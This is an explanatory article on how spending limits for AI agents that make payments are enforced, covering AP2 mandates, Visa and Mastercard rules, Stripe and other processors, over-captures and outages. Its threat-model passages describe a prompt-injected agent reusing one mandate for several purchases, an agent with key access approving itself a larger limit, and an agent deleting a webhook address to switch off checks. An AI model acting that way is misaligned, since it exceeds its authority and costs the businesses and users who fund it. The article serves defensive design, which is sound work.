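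The agent writes the mandate but can't approve it, so the user has to notice if the agent writes a limit of 2,000 dollars instead of 200. In one version of the design, the key that signs for the user belongs to the agent's company, so the signature is the company's assertion that the user agreed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the company to keep this key away from the agent. With access to the key, an agent could approve a larger limit for itself, just as an agent with an issuing credential can raise a card's limit.

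### Buying shoes while the user is away

AP2's sample data describe the purchase of a pair of gold sneakers, with a limit of 200 dollars and an actual price of 199. AP2's *Flow Examples* breaks such a purchase into steps, which for the sneakers would go like this:

1. The user asks for the sneakers. The agent writes an open Checkout Mandate for one pair from one shop and an open Payment Mandate for up to 200 dollars, payable only to that shop. In the sample, both expire after an hour.
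2. The trusted surface shows the conditions. The user agrees, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent that steals them can't use them.
3. The user leaves.
4. The agent fills a basket. The shop signs a record of the basket and its price, 199 dollars.
5. The agent signs closed mandates for this exact purchase. Both contain a fingerprint calculated from the shop's record, so nobody can attach the payment to a different basket.
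6. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks that 199 is within the limit and that the shop is the permitted one. It may involve the card network. If everything matches, it gives the agent a payment token.
7. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop compares the basket with the user's conditions and then asks its processor to take the payment.
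8. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and the shop return signed receipts.

In step 7, the shop can catch a mistake that an issuer can't, because the shop sees the items in the basket. A Checkout Mandate can list acceptable products by identifier and set the quantity of each that the agent must buy. The shop must refuse a basket with the wrong shoes or an extra pair of socks. But this check depends on the shop, which earns money from the sale. UCP, a shopping standard that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

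If the shop can't tell whether the basket meets a condition, it can return an error asking the user to come back and approve the exact purchase. AP2 requires a company to treat a condition as failed if it doesn't recognize it, so a new kind of limit can block a legitimate purchase but shouldn't let a forbidden one through.

### Does a signed mandate stop a payment?

Suppose the sneakers now cost 249 dollars and the agent signs a closed mandate for that amount anyway. The user's signature on the 200-dollar limit and the agent's signature on the purchase are both genuine. If nobody compares the two amounts, the payment can go through. The shop then already has the money by the time anyone uses the mandates to prove that the agent exceeded its authority.

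AP2 requires the credential provider to check the purchase against every condition in the Payment Mandate before it releases a payment credential, and to return an error if any condition fails. The provider must run this check in ordinary code, even if it uses a language model for other work. As written, AP2 is clearer than the Visa and Mastercard documents about who must refuse a purchase that fails the check.

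How well this works depends on who the credential provider is. AP2 allows one company to play several or all of the roles, and mentions that the agent's maker could also be the credential provider. The company would then check its own agent's purchases. The check can still work if it runs on a separate system that the agent can't change, but the user has to trust that the company built it that way.

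AP2 doesn't require the issuer to check the mandate. A Payment Mandate may go to the network and the issuer, and the payment message may include a signal that an agent is involved, but that signal doesn't include a 200-dollar limit. If the shop submits a charge for 249 dollars after the credential provider has approved 199, the issuer will approve it as long as the card's own limits allow it. The shop's processor or the network's restrictions on the token would have to stop it. AP2 requires the processor to confirm that the credential is "appropriately scoped to the Checkout" but doesn't specify how.

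The agent must also have no other way to pay. AP2 defines an error for shops that don't support mandates, after which the purchase can continue as an ordinary checkout. If the agent also has the user's card number, it could enter it at checkout and pay 249 dollars without any company checking for a mandate.

AP2 mandates can show what the user approved, what the shop offered and what the agent signed, which should help in a dispute. But AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records or how they should retrieve them. A mandate can also count against the user, since someone who signed a mandate for gold sneakers at up to 200 dollars will find it harder to dispute a 199-dollar charge for them.

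### Using one mandate several times

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or elsewhere overrides an agent's instructions. It therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and relies on the mandate's conditions to keep the worst-case loss "strictly bounded".

That claim holds for a single purchase if the credential provider does its job, but it's weaker for several purchases. An agent with a 200-dollar mandate could sign five closed mandates for 199 dollars each and send them at the same time. Each would pass the amount check, but together they would cost 995 dollars.

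AP2 requires an agent to wait until it hears that one purchase has failed before it signs another under the same mandate, but a hijacked agent is likely to break this rule. The companies on the other side of the transaction "MAY" reject overlapping mandates but don't have to, so a credential provider can follow AP2 without tracking which open mandates an agent has already used.

AP2 suggests putting the agent's signing key behind ordinary code that refuses to sign a second purchase. This would work even if someone hijacked the language model, provided the model couldn't reach the key or change the code. A user who can't see how the agent works could instead choose a credential provider that accepts each open mandate only once, unless the mandate explicitly allows repeated purchases.

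Some mandates allow multiple purchases. For these, AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a budget condition that caps the total across all purchases. To apply it, a company must add each approved amount to a running total. The credential provider is well placed to do this because it sees each purchase before it releases a credential, while a shop's processor sees only purchases at the shops it serves. If the agent can use two credential providers, neither sees the full total, just as with two cards.

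The unit of the budget condition is also unclear. Payment amounts in AP2 are whole numbers of cents, so 19900 means 199 dollars. The definition of a budget doesn't specify a unit, and its example is `1000.00`, which looks like dollars. If a user's software writes a 1,000-dollar budget as 100000 cents and the credential provider reads it as dollars, the agent gets a budget of 100,000 dollars. The definition of a single purchase's amount range does specify cents, but its example has a maximum of `100.50`, which isn't a whole number. Companies that exchange mandates should first test that they interpret a known limit the same way.

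A mandate can also limit the number of purchases, but AP2 doesn't make clear whether the count includes the purchase under review. If the maximum is 12, a company that counts only past purchases would allow a 13th.

### Verifiable Intent is mainly a record

Verifiable Intent, the signed-mandate format that Mastercard and Google introduced in March 2026, overlaps with AP2, but Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says the two serve different purposes. AP2 sets out how an agent, a shop and a payment company coordinate around the user's permission. Verifiable Intent is the "evidence layer", which lets each of them confirm what the user approved without relying on another company's private logs.

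A Verifiable Intent record contains the limits the user set and links the user to a cryptographic key, often one on the user's device. Different companies can see different parts of the record, so the shop might see the products, for example, while the issuer sees the amount. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, the introduction to the draft specification, says the format provides evidence that an agent's actions "were within the scope delegated by a human user".

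Kaushik expects issuers to be able to use this evidence when they authorize a payment. The issuer, which can decline the charge, would then see the user's limit. AP2 doesn't require this. But the issuer would need a way to receive or look up the record, and it would have to decline purchases that don't match. Neither Kaushik nor Mastercard's introduction reports an issuer doing this.

The details may still change because the FIDO Alliance is using AP2 and Verifiable Intent as a starting point for its payment specifications, in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. This gives the two largest card networks a chance to agree on who must check a mandate. Until they do, a company can truthfully advertise support for signed mandates without promising to decline purchases that break them.

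### Mandates that banks already enforce

Banks in India and the UK already enforce recurring payment mandates, in which the customer agrees once and someone else starts the later payments. AI agent payments raise the same problem, though these mandates weren't designed for them.

Under the Reserve Bank of India's rules, a cardholder registers a recurring payment with the card's issuer and confirms it with an extra check, such as a one-time code. If the amount varies, the cardholder also sets a maximum. The issuer must send a notice at least 24 hours before each charge, and the cardholder can use it to cancel that charge or the whole mandate.

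In June 2022, the Reserve Bank of India raised the amount that can go through without a new check to 15,000 rupees (less than 200 dollars). In December 2023, it set a higher limit of 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills. The cardholder must therefore confirm a 20,000-rupee charge for a software subscription, even if they had agreed to a higher maximum. Changing the mandate also requires the extra check, so a merchant can't raise the maximum by itself, and neither can an agent unless it can read the cardholder's codes.

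The thresholds apply to each payment, so they don't work as a monthly budget. The UK's variable recurring payments (VRPs), which let a payment company make transfers from a customer's bank account without the customer approving each one, do include a budget. The customer is shown a maximum for each payment and a maximum for a period, such as a month, beforehand and approves both at the bank. Neither maximum has a standard amount.

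For example, a customer might allow up to £200 per payment and £500 a month. If the payment company sends three requests for £200 in the same month, the bank pays the first two and must refuse the third, because it would bring the total to £600. To raise the £500 limit, the payment company has to ask for a new consent, which the customer approves at the bank.

The bank stores the limit, keeps the running total and sends the money, so it doesn't have to trust the payment company's count. An agent that worked through such a company could misunderstand its task and buy the wrong shoes without the bank knowing, but it couldn't spend more than £500 a month under that consent.

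VRPs also avoid the gap between authorization and capture. A VRP is a bank transfer, so the amount the bank checks is the amount that leaves the account.

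## When can a charge exceed the limit?

A card can be charged more than its limit even when every system is working normally. Unlike the bank in a variable recurring payment, a card issuer approves a purchase before it knows the final amount, and it may compare the request with an out-of-date running total. Outages also let some charges through, but the cases below can all happen without one.

### Totals that lag behind the spending

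Stripe updates the spending totals for its cumulative limits on a "best-effort basis", and a purchase can take up to 30 seconds to appear in them. Until then, Stripe may check new requests against a total that omits that purchase.

The following is a worst-case model, not something Stripe has reported happening. Let S be the spending already counted, L the cumulative limit, a the per-authorization limit, and k the number of requests that arrive before the total updates. Each request can be as large as a, but it also has to fit within the remaining allowance as Stripe sees it, which is L − S. Total spending can therefore reach:

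S + k × min(a, L − S)

Suppose a card has a limit of 500 dollars, Stripe has counted 400 dollars of spending, and the per-authorization limit is 100 dollars. If ten requests for 100 dollars arrive before the total updates, each appears to fit within the card's limit, and total spending reaches 400 + 10 × 100 = 1,400 dollars.

The excess is largest when the remaining allowance equals the per-authorization limit a, as in this example. With k requests, it is then (k − 1) × a, or 900 dollars for the ten requests here. If Stripe had already counted 450 dollars, each request could be at most 50 dollars, and the total could reach only 950. If it had counted 200 dollars, the total could reach 1,200.

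So a low per-authorization limit also reduces how far spending can exceed the cumulative limit. Lowering the per-authorization limit from 100 dollars to 25 reduces the largest possible excess from 900 dollars to 225. Without one, ten requests on an unused card could each be approved for the full cumulative limit of 500 dollars, for a total of 5,000.

The value of k is unknown. An agent that fills in one checkout form at a time may not complete two purchases in 30 seconds. Several agents sharing a card, or a program that pays without using a web page, could complete many more. If the limit applies to the cardholder, requests from all of that cardholder's cards count toward k.

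The business probably can't recover this excess through an authorization dispute, because Stripe approved all ten charges. The business would have to return the goods or ask the merchants for refunds.

### Reserving the money at once

The account's balance is a stricter limit than the running total, because Stripe holds the money when it approves a purchase and doesn't mention a delay like the one for spending totals. If the account in the example had only 100 dollars left, the first purchase should use up the balance and Stripe should decline the other nine. To limit a single agent this way, the business has to give that agent its own account.

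In its documentation, Cross River gives no figure for any lag in its counters and doesn't promise to update them before it decides the next request.

A business can reserve money in its own authorization server, but charges can still exceed the balance if the server approves each one before reserving the money for it. HCB, which provides Stripe-issued cards to member organizations, checks the organization's balance when Stripe asks it to approve a charge. It records the pending charge only when Stripe sends a second message after the decision. Two requests close together could both be approved against the same balance, unless HCB's code prevents this in a way its guide doesn't describe. A server can avoid this problem by subtracting the amount in the same step as it approves the charge.

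### Tips and other over-captures

Even a perfectly current total covers only what merchants have asked the issuer to approve. In an over-capture, the merchant claims more than that.

According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, spending controls don't apply to captures, so a merchant can collect more than the card's limit allows. In an example from Stripe's guide for agents, a merchant gets approval for 75 dollars and then collects 92. If the card had an all-time limit of 80 dollars, Stripe would approve the 75, and the capture would take the card 12 dollars over its limit.

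The extra 17 dollars could be a tip, a fee or a mistake. The card network's rules allow some of these additions. Toast's *MasterCard*, a help page from a restaurant software company, describes a 20 percent tolerance for orders placed online or by phone with US restaurants. If an agent orders lunch for 100 dollars on a Mastercard, the restaurant can add a tip of up to 20 dollars after the approval. If the tip is larger, the issuer can charge back only the amount above 20 dollars.

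Processors count the extra money differently. Stripe includes both authorizations and captures in a card's total, so an over-capture leaves less for the next purchase. Cross River doesn't apply its limits to the messages in which merchants claim their money, so the extra apparently isn't counted.

Suppose an agent keeps making 100-dollar purchases on a card with a lifetime limit of 1,000 dollars, and merchants capture each purchase at 120 dollars. Cross River's counter would allow ten purchases, costing 1,200 dollars in total. Stripe would decline the ninth purchase, after 960 dollars of spending, if each capture arrived before the next purchase.

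According to Evolved's *Mastercard Transaction Processing Excellence Program*, Mastercard discourages mismatched amounts by charging a fee when a merchant marks an authorization as final and then claims a different amount. The fee may persuade merchants to fix their systems, but the cardholder still pays the 92 dollars.

### Recovering the excess

A business can't dispute an authorization, so it has to wait for the capture. Stripe's *Dispute reasons* puts over-captures under "No valid authorization". Only the API lists this reason, so a business using Stripe's dashboard has to choose "Other" and explain.

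The business can dispute only the amount above the authorization. In the example, that is $17, even though the card went over its limit by $12. The card's limit doesn't affect the dispute because the merchant never saw it. Stripe warns that merchants in some categories may over-capture by certain amounts, and that the networks don't allow authorization disputes for some other categories.

A business has 65 days from the transaction date to dispute an over-capture on Visa and 80 days on Mastercard, according to the limits for authorization disputes in Stripe's *Issuing disputes*. These deadlines are easy to miss because Stripe tells businesses that use agent cards that an unsubmitted dispute expires 110 days after the transaction clears. A business that submits its 17-dollar dispute on day 90 loses even though it is within the 110 days.

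Each dispute also gets only one attempt, because Stripe doesn't accept changes or further evidence after submission. The networks reject disputes below a minimum amount, which Stripe doesn't specify. An agent that makes hundreds of small purchases could therefore lose a dollar on each with no way to dispute any of them.

A dispute typically takes 30 to 90 days, and the business usually bears the loss in the meantime. According to Stripe's *How to submit Issuing disputes*, the money returns to the business's balance only if the business wins. Stripe's *Provisional credits* describes credits during a dispute, but only for eligible UK and EU customers disputing fraud or unauthorized payments. An over-capture on a purchase the agent really made is unlikely to qualify.

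US law gives some cardholders more protection. For consumer debit cards, Regulation E may require Stripe to provide a temporary credit while it investigates. Regulation Z gives business credit card holders less protection, mainly against use by someone who had no authorization. That helps if a thief copies the card number, but probably not if a supplier adds 17 dollars to a genuine order.

Stripe suggests having an agent compare each final amount with its authorization and file disputes automatically. The comparison is subtraction, so an ordinary program can do it and the agent doesn't need a key. The program should also have a record of the tips the business agreed to, or it will dispute charges that the business owes.

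### Captures with no approval behind them

In a force capture, which Stripe calls a force post, the merchant claims money without a matching approved authorization. HCB warns that merchants can use one to push through a purchase that the issuer declined. For example, if an agent attempts a $150 order on a card with a $100 limit, the issuer declines it, but the merchant can still submit a claim for $150.

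An agent can't submit a force capture unless it controls a merchant's account, but it does choose which merchants receive the card number. Restricting a card to one merchant identifier makes the agent less likely to give the number to a dishonest shop, if the agent learns that the card won't work there before trying it. The restriction doesn't help once the shop has the number.

Force captures have legitimate uses. HCB's example is food sold on an aircraft without an internet connection, where the card reader can't contact the issuer.

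A single-use card doesn't stop force captures, because network rules oblige Stripe to pay them even on a canceled card. In an example from Stripe, the card is used for a 15-dollar payment, and a merchant then force-captures another 5 dollars. Stripe says the business may need to file a dispute. Because none of the 5 dollars was approved, the business should be able to dispute all of it.

An empty balance doesn't stop over-captures or force captures either. HCB can't reject them, and it reports that both push its member organizations' balances below zero. A business that gives cards to its own customers faces the same problem. It has to pay the charge first and then recover the money from the merchant or the customer.

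Complete Merchant Solutions' *Fee Adjustments* lists a new Mastercard fee of 9 cents per force capture in the United States, starting in April 2026. The fee could add up for a large merchant with a faulty system, but it won't deter someone who is taking 150 dollars.

### Captures that arrive late

Hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days to capture a payment. Visa's *Authorization and Reversal Processing Requirements for Merchants* (2023) allows seven days for most other online purchases that begin with an estimated amount.

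If a merchant takes too long to capture a payment, Stripe can release the hold and return the money to the business's balance. The merchant may still capture the payment afterwards. Suppose an account contains $500 and an agent orders a desk for $300. The hold expires before the merchant captures the payment, so the balance returns to $500, and the agent spends all of it on other things. When the merchant then captures the $300, the agent has spent $800 in total, $300 more than the account held.

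An all-time limit of 500 dollars on the card would prevent this if the desk purchase still counted toward the limit after the hold expired. Stripe's guides don't explain whether it does. The only event Cross River lists as lowering a card's counters is a reversal, in which the merchant cancels all or part of an authorization. An expired hold should therefore keep counting there.

Some late captures never reach the issuer because the seller's processor blocks them. Stripe, for example, cancels an uncaptured payment when its authorization expires, according to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*. The business paying for the desk usually can't tell which processor the seller uses.

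Stripe accepts an expired authorization as grounds for a "No valid authorization" dispute. But if the desk arrived, the supplier can still seek payment another way.

### Holds that grow

Sometimes a merchant requests an incremental authorization, which adds to the amount on hold, before it captures the payment. For example, a hotel might hold $100 at check-in and request another $20 when the guest orders room service. Unlike an over-capture, this request goes to the issuer, which can decline it.

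Visa lets any merchant authorize an estimate and then increase it any number of times, by any amount, while the authorization is valid. The estimate must be genuine, and the merchant must tell the cardholder that it isn't final and that more requests may follow. If an agent made the booking, the agent may be the only one that reads this notice.

A cumulative limit should count each increase, since Stripe adds approved increases to the original authorization. Stripe doesn't make clear whether a per-authorization limit applies to each increase or to the new total. If it applies only to each increase, a hotel could charge $300 to a card limited to $100 per authorization, through one request for $100 and two increases of $100 each.

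When a business has its own authorization server, Stripe's request to that server includes both the amount already approved and the amount of the increase, so the server can add them and compare the total with the limit.

If the issuer declines the increase, the original approval for 100 dollars remains valid, and the hotel could still capture 120. The business could dispute the extra 20 dollars as an over-capture if the network's rules for hotels allow it.

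Stripe also extends an authorization's expiry date when it approves an increase, but according to Visa's guide, an increase gives the merchant no extra time. A business that wants to dispute a late capture should check when the network's validity period ends, because the expiry date in its Stripe account may be later.

### Subscriptions on expired cards

A subscription that an agent started for one project can continue after the card's expiry date, because Stripe permits recurring authorizations on expired cards. These charges are still subject to the card's spending limits, but a monthly limit of 50 dollars allows up to 50 dollars every month.

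At Stripe, canceling the card or deactivating the cardholder stops future recurring authorizations. Other issuers may be less strict. TabaPay's *Upcoming Billing Change*, which explains a Mastercard fee for recurring payments that use outdated card details, mentions that some issuers may temporarily approve these payments. Outdated details include those of accounts the issuer has reported as closed. A business should ask its issuer whether canceling a card stops all subscriptions immediately.

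Free trials can delay the first charge. A subscription service may begin with a card verification, which checks the card without requesting money. By default, Stripe approves verifications that pass basic security checks. A verification for zero dollars isn't among the events that use up a single-use card, so the service could collect the first month's fee when the trial ends. Stripe would then cancel the card and decline the second month's charge. To avoid paying at all, the business has to cancel the card before the trial ends.

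### Exchange rates

For a purchase in another currency, Stripe calculates the hold from the card network's daily exchange rate, which can change before capture.

Suppose an agent with a 100-dollar limit buys something for 90 euros. At 1.10 dollars to the euro, the authorization is for 99 dollars and passes. If the rate is 1.13 when the merchant captures the payment, the same 90 euros costs 101.70 dollars.

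The merchant claimed exactly the amount it requested, so the business is unlikely to win a dispute over the extra 2.70 dollars. The business can avoid the problem by setting the limit somewhat below the amount it is willing to lose, or by restricting the agent to sellers that charge in the card's currency. Exchange rates also affect other disputes, because Stripe refunds successful ones in the transaction's original currency.

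### Which safeguard stops which charge?

The table applies to Stripe's cards. "Canceling the card" means canceling it before the extra charge arrives.

| Cause of the extra charge | Would a single-use card stop it? | Would canceling the card stop it? | Would an empty balance stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several purchases before the total updates | It should stop all but the first, though Stripe doesn't specify how fast it cancels the card | Yes | Yes |
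| Tip, fee or other over-capture | No | No | No |
| Force capture | No | No | No |
| Late capture | No | No | No |
| Incremental authorization | It should, because Stripe cancels the card after the first approval | Yes, but the merchant can still over-capture | Yes, but the merchant can still over-capture |
| Recurring charge on an expired card | Yes, after the first payment | Yes | Yes |
| Exchange rate change before capture | No | No | No |

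The three safeguards work when the merchant has to send a new authorization request, but not when it only has to submit a capture.

Companies that sell single-use cards acknowledge some of these gaps. Spendesk's *Lifespan and FAQ of our single-use cards* tells customers to contact support if a merchant charges a card more than once. Fluz's *Create Single Use Virtual Cards* advises businesses to add a spending limit and a lock date if a second charge would be "a real loss". Fluz also recommends a lifetime limit instead of a daily or monthly one. These settings help prevent ordinary second purchases, but a spending limit wouldn't stop a force capture that the issuer has to process.

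### Can a network reject a mismatched capture?

Mastercard introduced stricter clearing controls, called InControl, in July 2025, according to *Credit Card Merchant Fees* by Merchant Cost Consulting, a firm that advises merchants on their card costs. For cards that issuing banks choose to enroll, Mastercard's system can reject a merchant's claim if the amount or merchant category doesn't match the approved authorization.

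On an enrolled card, the merchant that got approval for 75 dollars shouldn't be able to collect 92. A force capture should also fail because it has no approved authorization to match, although the firm doesn't discuss that case. These controls would close the largest gap in the table, but they could also block charges the business wants to pay, such as an agreed tip.

Stripe's guides to spending controls and captures don't mention these controls. A business that wants a firm limit at capture should ask its issuer whether the agent's cards can be enrolled. It should also ask what happens to a rejected claim, because the merchant may still be owed the money.

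Matching may become easier on other Mastercard cards. From 23 October 2026, US and Canadian issuers must be able to receive data that links a merchant's claim to its authorization, according to *October 2026 Card Network Articles Under Development* by Marqeta, which processes card payments for issuers. The data would help an issuer notice an over-capture, but the listing doesn't require the issuer to reject the over-capture.

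At self-service fuel pumps, if the issuer approves only part of the requested amount, the final charge must not exceed that part, according to Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* of June 2025. An online purchase by an agent is much closer to the restaurant example, where a merchant can charge more than the approved amount without breaking the rules.

### Mercury's promise

Mercury tells customers that an agent "can never spend above these limits" and that Mercury's protections cap their exposure at the limits on the agent cards they created. This reasonably describes what the agent can do, provided Mercury's totals are up to date, but it is a much stronger claim when applied to what merchants can charge.

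Mercury's agent cards are Mastercard cards. If an agent has 100 dollars left on one and uses all of it to order lunch from a US restaurant, the 20 percent tolerance would let the restaurant add a 20-dollar tip. The business would then pay 120 dollars, even though the agent hadn't raised its limit or created another card. The clearing controls might prevent this if the issuing bank had enrolled the card, but Mercury's help article doesn't mention them. It doesn't discuss over-captures, force captures or delays in updating totals either.

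The article says that customers keep their normal dispute rights and are responsible for how their agents use the cards. The binding terms are in the Mercury IO Charge Card Agreement for credit and the Column Commercial Debit Card Agreement for debit. Before relying on the word "never", a business should check whether its agreement makes it liable for charges above the limit. It can also ask Mercury to confirm in writing who pays when a merchant captures more than Mercury approved.

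## What happens when the issuer's system is slow or down?

A card's limit works only if the system that applies it responds in time. Three systems can approve or decline an agent's purchase: the business's own authorization server, the issuer processor and the card network. A shop can't wait long for a reply, so when one system doesn't respond, another approves or declines the purchase in its place, often using fewer rules.

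When a check returns no answer, it can either fail open, which lets the purchase go through, or fail closed, which blocks it. Failing closed can stop an agent from buying something the business needs, while failing open lets it buy anything the remaining checks allow.

Suppose a business stores a limit of 100 dollars per authorization at Stripe, and its own server approves charges only from Acme Supplies. A malicious web page sends the agent to a different shop. If the shop charges 150 dollars, Stripe declines the purchase without contacting the server. If it charges 90 dollars, the purchase is within the stored limit, so Stripe contacts the server, which declines because the shop isn't Acme Supplies.

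### When the business's server doesn't answer

Stripe asks the server whether to approve a charge through a webhook, an automatic message sent to a web address the recipient has chosen. If the server doesn't answer within two seconds, Stripe approves or declines the charge according to a setting in the business's dashboard. If that setting is "approve", the 90-dollar charge from the wrong shop goes through, but the 150-dollar charge still fails because it exceeds the stored limit.

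Stripe suggests that businesses use this server to compare the merchant with the agent's task, compare the amount with the order's budget, and look for an unusual number of purchases. A timeout removes all of these checks. According to Stripe's guide for agents, Stripe then falls back to "the card's default rules", but those can't include checks that exist only in the business's code.

A server can also fail while still answering every request. According to Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations*, a reply counts as an error if it names an invalid version of Stripe's API or if Stripe can't process it. A routine update that breaks the reply's format could therefore disable the merchant check.

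The agent itself may cause the failure. If it gets stuck in a loop and attempts hundreds of purchases, the server may slow down and miss the deadline to respond just when the business needs it to decline purchases.

If Stripe has no address to send the webhook to, it approves every charge that passes its own checks, even if it is set to decline on a timeout. An agent that could delete the address would disable the server's checks without causing a timeout.

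Stripe also offers a middle option called Autopilot, which was still in public preview. When the business's server is down or sends an invalid reply, Autopilot uses preset rules to decide whether to approve the payment. A business must contact Stripe support to configure it, and Stripe's guide doesn't list the available rules.

### What other processors do

Processors differ both in how long they wait and in what they do next.

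| Processor | Time the server has to answer | What happens without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 2 seconds | Approves or declines, as the business has configured |
| Increase | 4 seconds | Declines, unless the business has arranged conditional approvals |
| Lithic | 6 seconds | Declines |
| Marqeta, with Commando Mode | Not stated | Applies rules set in advance |
| Paymentology | A preset time, length not stated | Declines, or approves charges that meet preset criteria |

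A longer deadline doesn't necessarily help, because the merchant or its bank may give up before the server answers. Lithic, which processes cards for other companies, allows servers six seconds, but *Auth Stream Access (ASA)* recommends answering within three. A business whose server takes longer may see more merchants void purchases shortly after the business approves them.

Late and repeated messages can also make the business's own records wrong. If Lithic can't connect to the business's server, or the server reports an internal error, Lithic immediately sends the request again. In rare cases the server receives the same request twice. A server that subtracts each purchase from an agent's budget has to recognize the duplicate, or it will subtract $180 for a $90 order.

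Some businesses that use Increase keep a card's account nearly empty and transfer in the exact amount when they approve a purchase. Increase's *Real-time decisions* warns that if the transfer succeeds but the approval misses the deadline, Increase declines the purchase and the money stays in the account. A business that relies on the low balance as a second spending limit therefore has to move the money back before the agent tries again.

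Marqeta's *Commando Mode* describes a fallback for cards that the business's server normally funds one purchase at a time. If the server times out or returns an error, Marqeta can approve or decline the purchase under preset rules and send the business the missed notices later. According to Marqeta's API reference, Commando Mode also switches the cards to another source of money and turns on the authorization and spending controls the business has specified. The fallback won't include a merchant check that exists only on the server, so the business has to add an equivalent control.

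Paymentology, another processor, sells both approaches. In its *Stand-in Processing*, BasicSTIP fails closed by declining every charge that gets no answer. EnhancedSTIP fails open by approving charges that meet the client's criteria, such as spending limits and account balances, and declines the rest.

### When the processor doesn't answer

If Stripe itself has a problem, its stored limits may not help either, and the decision can pass to the card network's stand-in processing (STIP). According to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, every issuer on Visa's network has this backup and sets its own parameters for it.

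Those parameters are much coarser than a limit on one card. According to Visa's *Smarter STIP*, the traditional rules apply to a whole bank identification number (BIN), the leading digits that identify the issuer. Cards with 100-dollar and 5,000-dollar limits get the same treatment if they share a BIN. If the issuer's rule allowed online purchases of up to 200 dollars, Visa would approve the 150-dollar charge at the wrong shop.

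Stand-in rules can also screen for fraud. Galileo, another processor, includes a risky country and a risk score above the issuer's threshold in its list of Visa decline reasons. But a hijacked agent using its own card at an ordinary shop may show neither sign.

A business can influence the network's decision through Stripe only if it has a dedicated BIN, one it doesn't share with other companies. It can then ask for Stripe Autopilot, which applies when the network can't reach Stripe and is a separate product from the Autopilot described above.

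The network can also approve a purchase that Stripe declines, presumably because Stripe's refusal arrives too late. Stripe tells businesses to treat such a purchase as approved. Stripe holds no funds for it, but the merchant may still capture the payment.

The agent can spend the same money twice if a purchase has no hold or if the hold expires before a late capture. Stripe doesn't specify whether a purchase approved without a hold counts toward the card's cumulative limit before capture, so that limit may not prevent the overspending.

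Businesses could easily miss these approvals in their records. Stripe (2024) introduced records of the network's decisions with its December 2024 API version, but gave the approvals the reason `card_active`, which also marks ordinary approvals. It gave declines the reason `webhook_error`, which suggests a fault in the business's server. Stripe's current guides use `network_fallback` for both. A business on an older API version may need to check which reason it receives.

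### Giving the network better information

An issuer can reduce the problem by sharing card limits with the network beforehand. Issuers use Mastercard's Account Balance Listing service to send the network a spending limit for each card number. They can also use its Contingency Manager service to set special stand-in rules for planned maintenance or a cyberattack.

A shared limit is only as current as the last update. Suppose an issuer tells the network in the morning that a card has 100 dollars left, and the agent spends 80 before the issuer's system fails. Unless the issuer has sent a new figure, the network may allow another 100 dollars.

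Both networks also use AI to make stand-in decisions. Visa's model, introduced in October 2020, uses an account's past transactions to predict what the issuer would have decided. Visa reports that the model's decisions match issuers' decisions more than 95 percent of the time.

That figure doesn't mean the model will enforce 95 percent of agents' limits. A new single-use card has no history for the model to learn from, and a card that has never reached its cap has no refusals that would reveal it. Visa also built the model to approve more legitimate purchases during outages, which helps shoppers but not a business whose main concern is a firm limit.

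### Which rules survive?

The table follows the example through both failures at Stripe. The last column assumes that the network approves the charge.

| Rule | Business's server fails, default is to approve | Business's server fails, default is to decline | Stripe fails, network approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant check in the business's server | No effect | Stripe declines everything that needed the check | No effect |
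| Per-authorization limit stored at Stripe | Still applies | Still applies | Applies only if the network has an equivalent rule |
| Cumulative limit stored at Stripe | Still applies, with the usual delay | Still applies, with the usual delay | Applies only if the network has an equivalent rule |
| Account balance | Still applies | Still applies | Doesn't stop the charge, and Stripe holds no funds |

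Moving the merchant check into Stripe's authorization rules would keep it working if the business's server fails, because Stripe applies those rules itself. Lithic similarly recommends that its customers use its rules for any check the rules can express, instead of running a server that every card payment depends on.

A rule stored at the processor can't look up a customer's order in the business's database. The business could store the expected merchant and the highest acceptable price at the processor, and use its own server only to confirm that the order is still open. If the server timed out, only that confirmation would be lost.

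### What happened in past outages

Visa describes two large failures from 2019, before it began using its AI model. On 15 February, a large Canadian processor was down for eight hours, and all 600,000 payments that went to stand-in processing failed. On 17 January, one of the largest banks in Latin America had a three-hour outage. Visa reports 200,000 declined payments and an approval rate of 49 percent, which implies about 390,000 attempts.

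In the Canadian outage, the system failed closed. No purchase could exceed a limit through stand-in approval, but customers couldn't buy anything either. In the Latin American outage, roughly 190,000 payments went through without a decision from the bank itself.

On average, Visa approved 67 percent of payments during stand-in processing, compared with 93 percent when issuers decided for themselves. Visa says this is because issuers tended to write overly cautious rules. But it doesn't report how many of the approved payments the issuers would have refused, so these figures don't measure how often Visa approved charges that a card's limit should have blocked.

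Recent incidents at Lithic were smaller or less well documented. Pingoru's *Card Network Connectivity Disruption* (2026), an outage tracker's copy of Lithic's notice, records that the card network's stand-in system approved or declined payments in Lithic's place for five minutes on the evening of 13 May 2026. Lithic warned that these decisions might have differed from normal, but did not say how many payments were involved. It posted the notice about 13 hours later, so a business that relied on the status page would not have known until the next day.

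A network failure can make an issuer lose control of some purchases even when the issuer's own systems are working. On 9 March 2025, Mastercard had an intermittent worldwide problem routing authorization requests, according to Pingoru (2025). The incident lasted an hour and 41 minutes, and Lithic told its customers to expect more stand-in decisions.

Other incidents mainly blocked payments. In July 2024, Lithic's authorization service failed on 2 to 3 percent of requests for about an hour, according to IsDown's *Unexpected Declines* (2024). In November 2025, some Mastercard payments at one issuer were unexpectedly declined during an incident that lasted about six hours, according to IsDown's *Investigating unexpected declines* (2025).

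### What to configure

For most agent cards, declining is the safer timeout setting. An agent ordering printer paper can usually try again in an hour, unlike a person whose card fails at a restaurant. The business should tell the agent to wait after a decline and not to try another card, since the limit may not apply to that card.

Stripe's timeout setting is in the account's Issuing settings and appears to cover all of the account's cards. A business that wants employees' cards to keep working during an outage may therefore need a separate account for agents. If it also needs agents' cards to work during an outage, it can ask Stripe about Autopilot and allow only small charges during that time.

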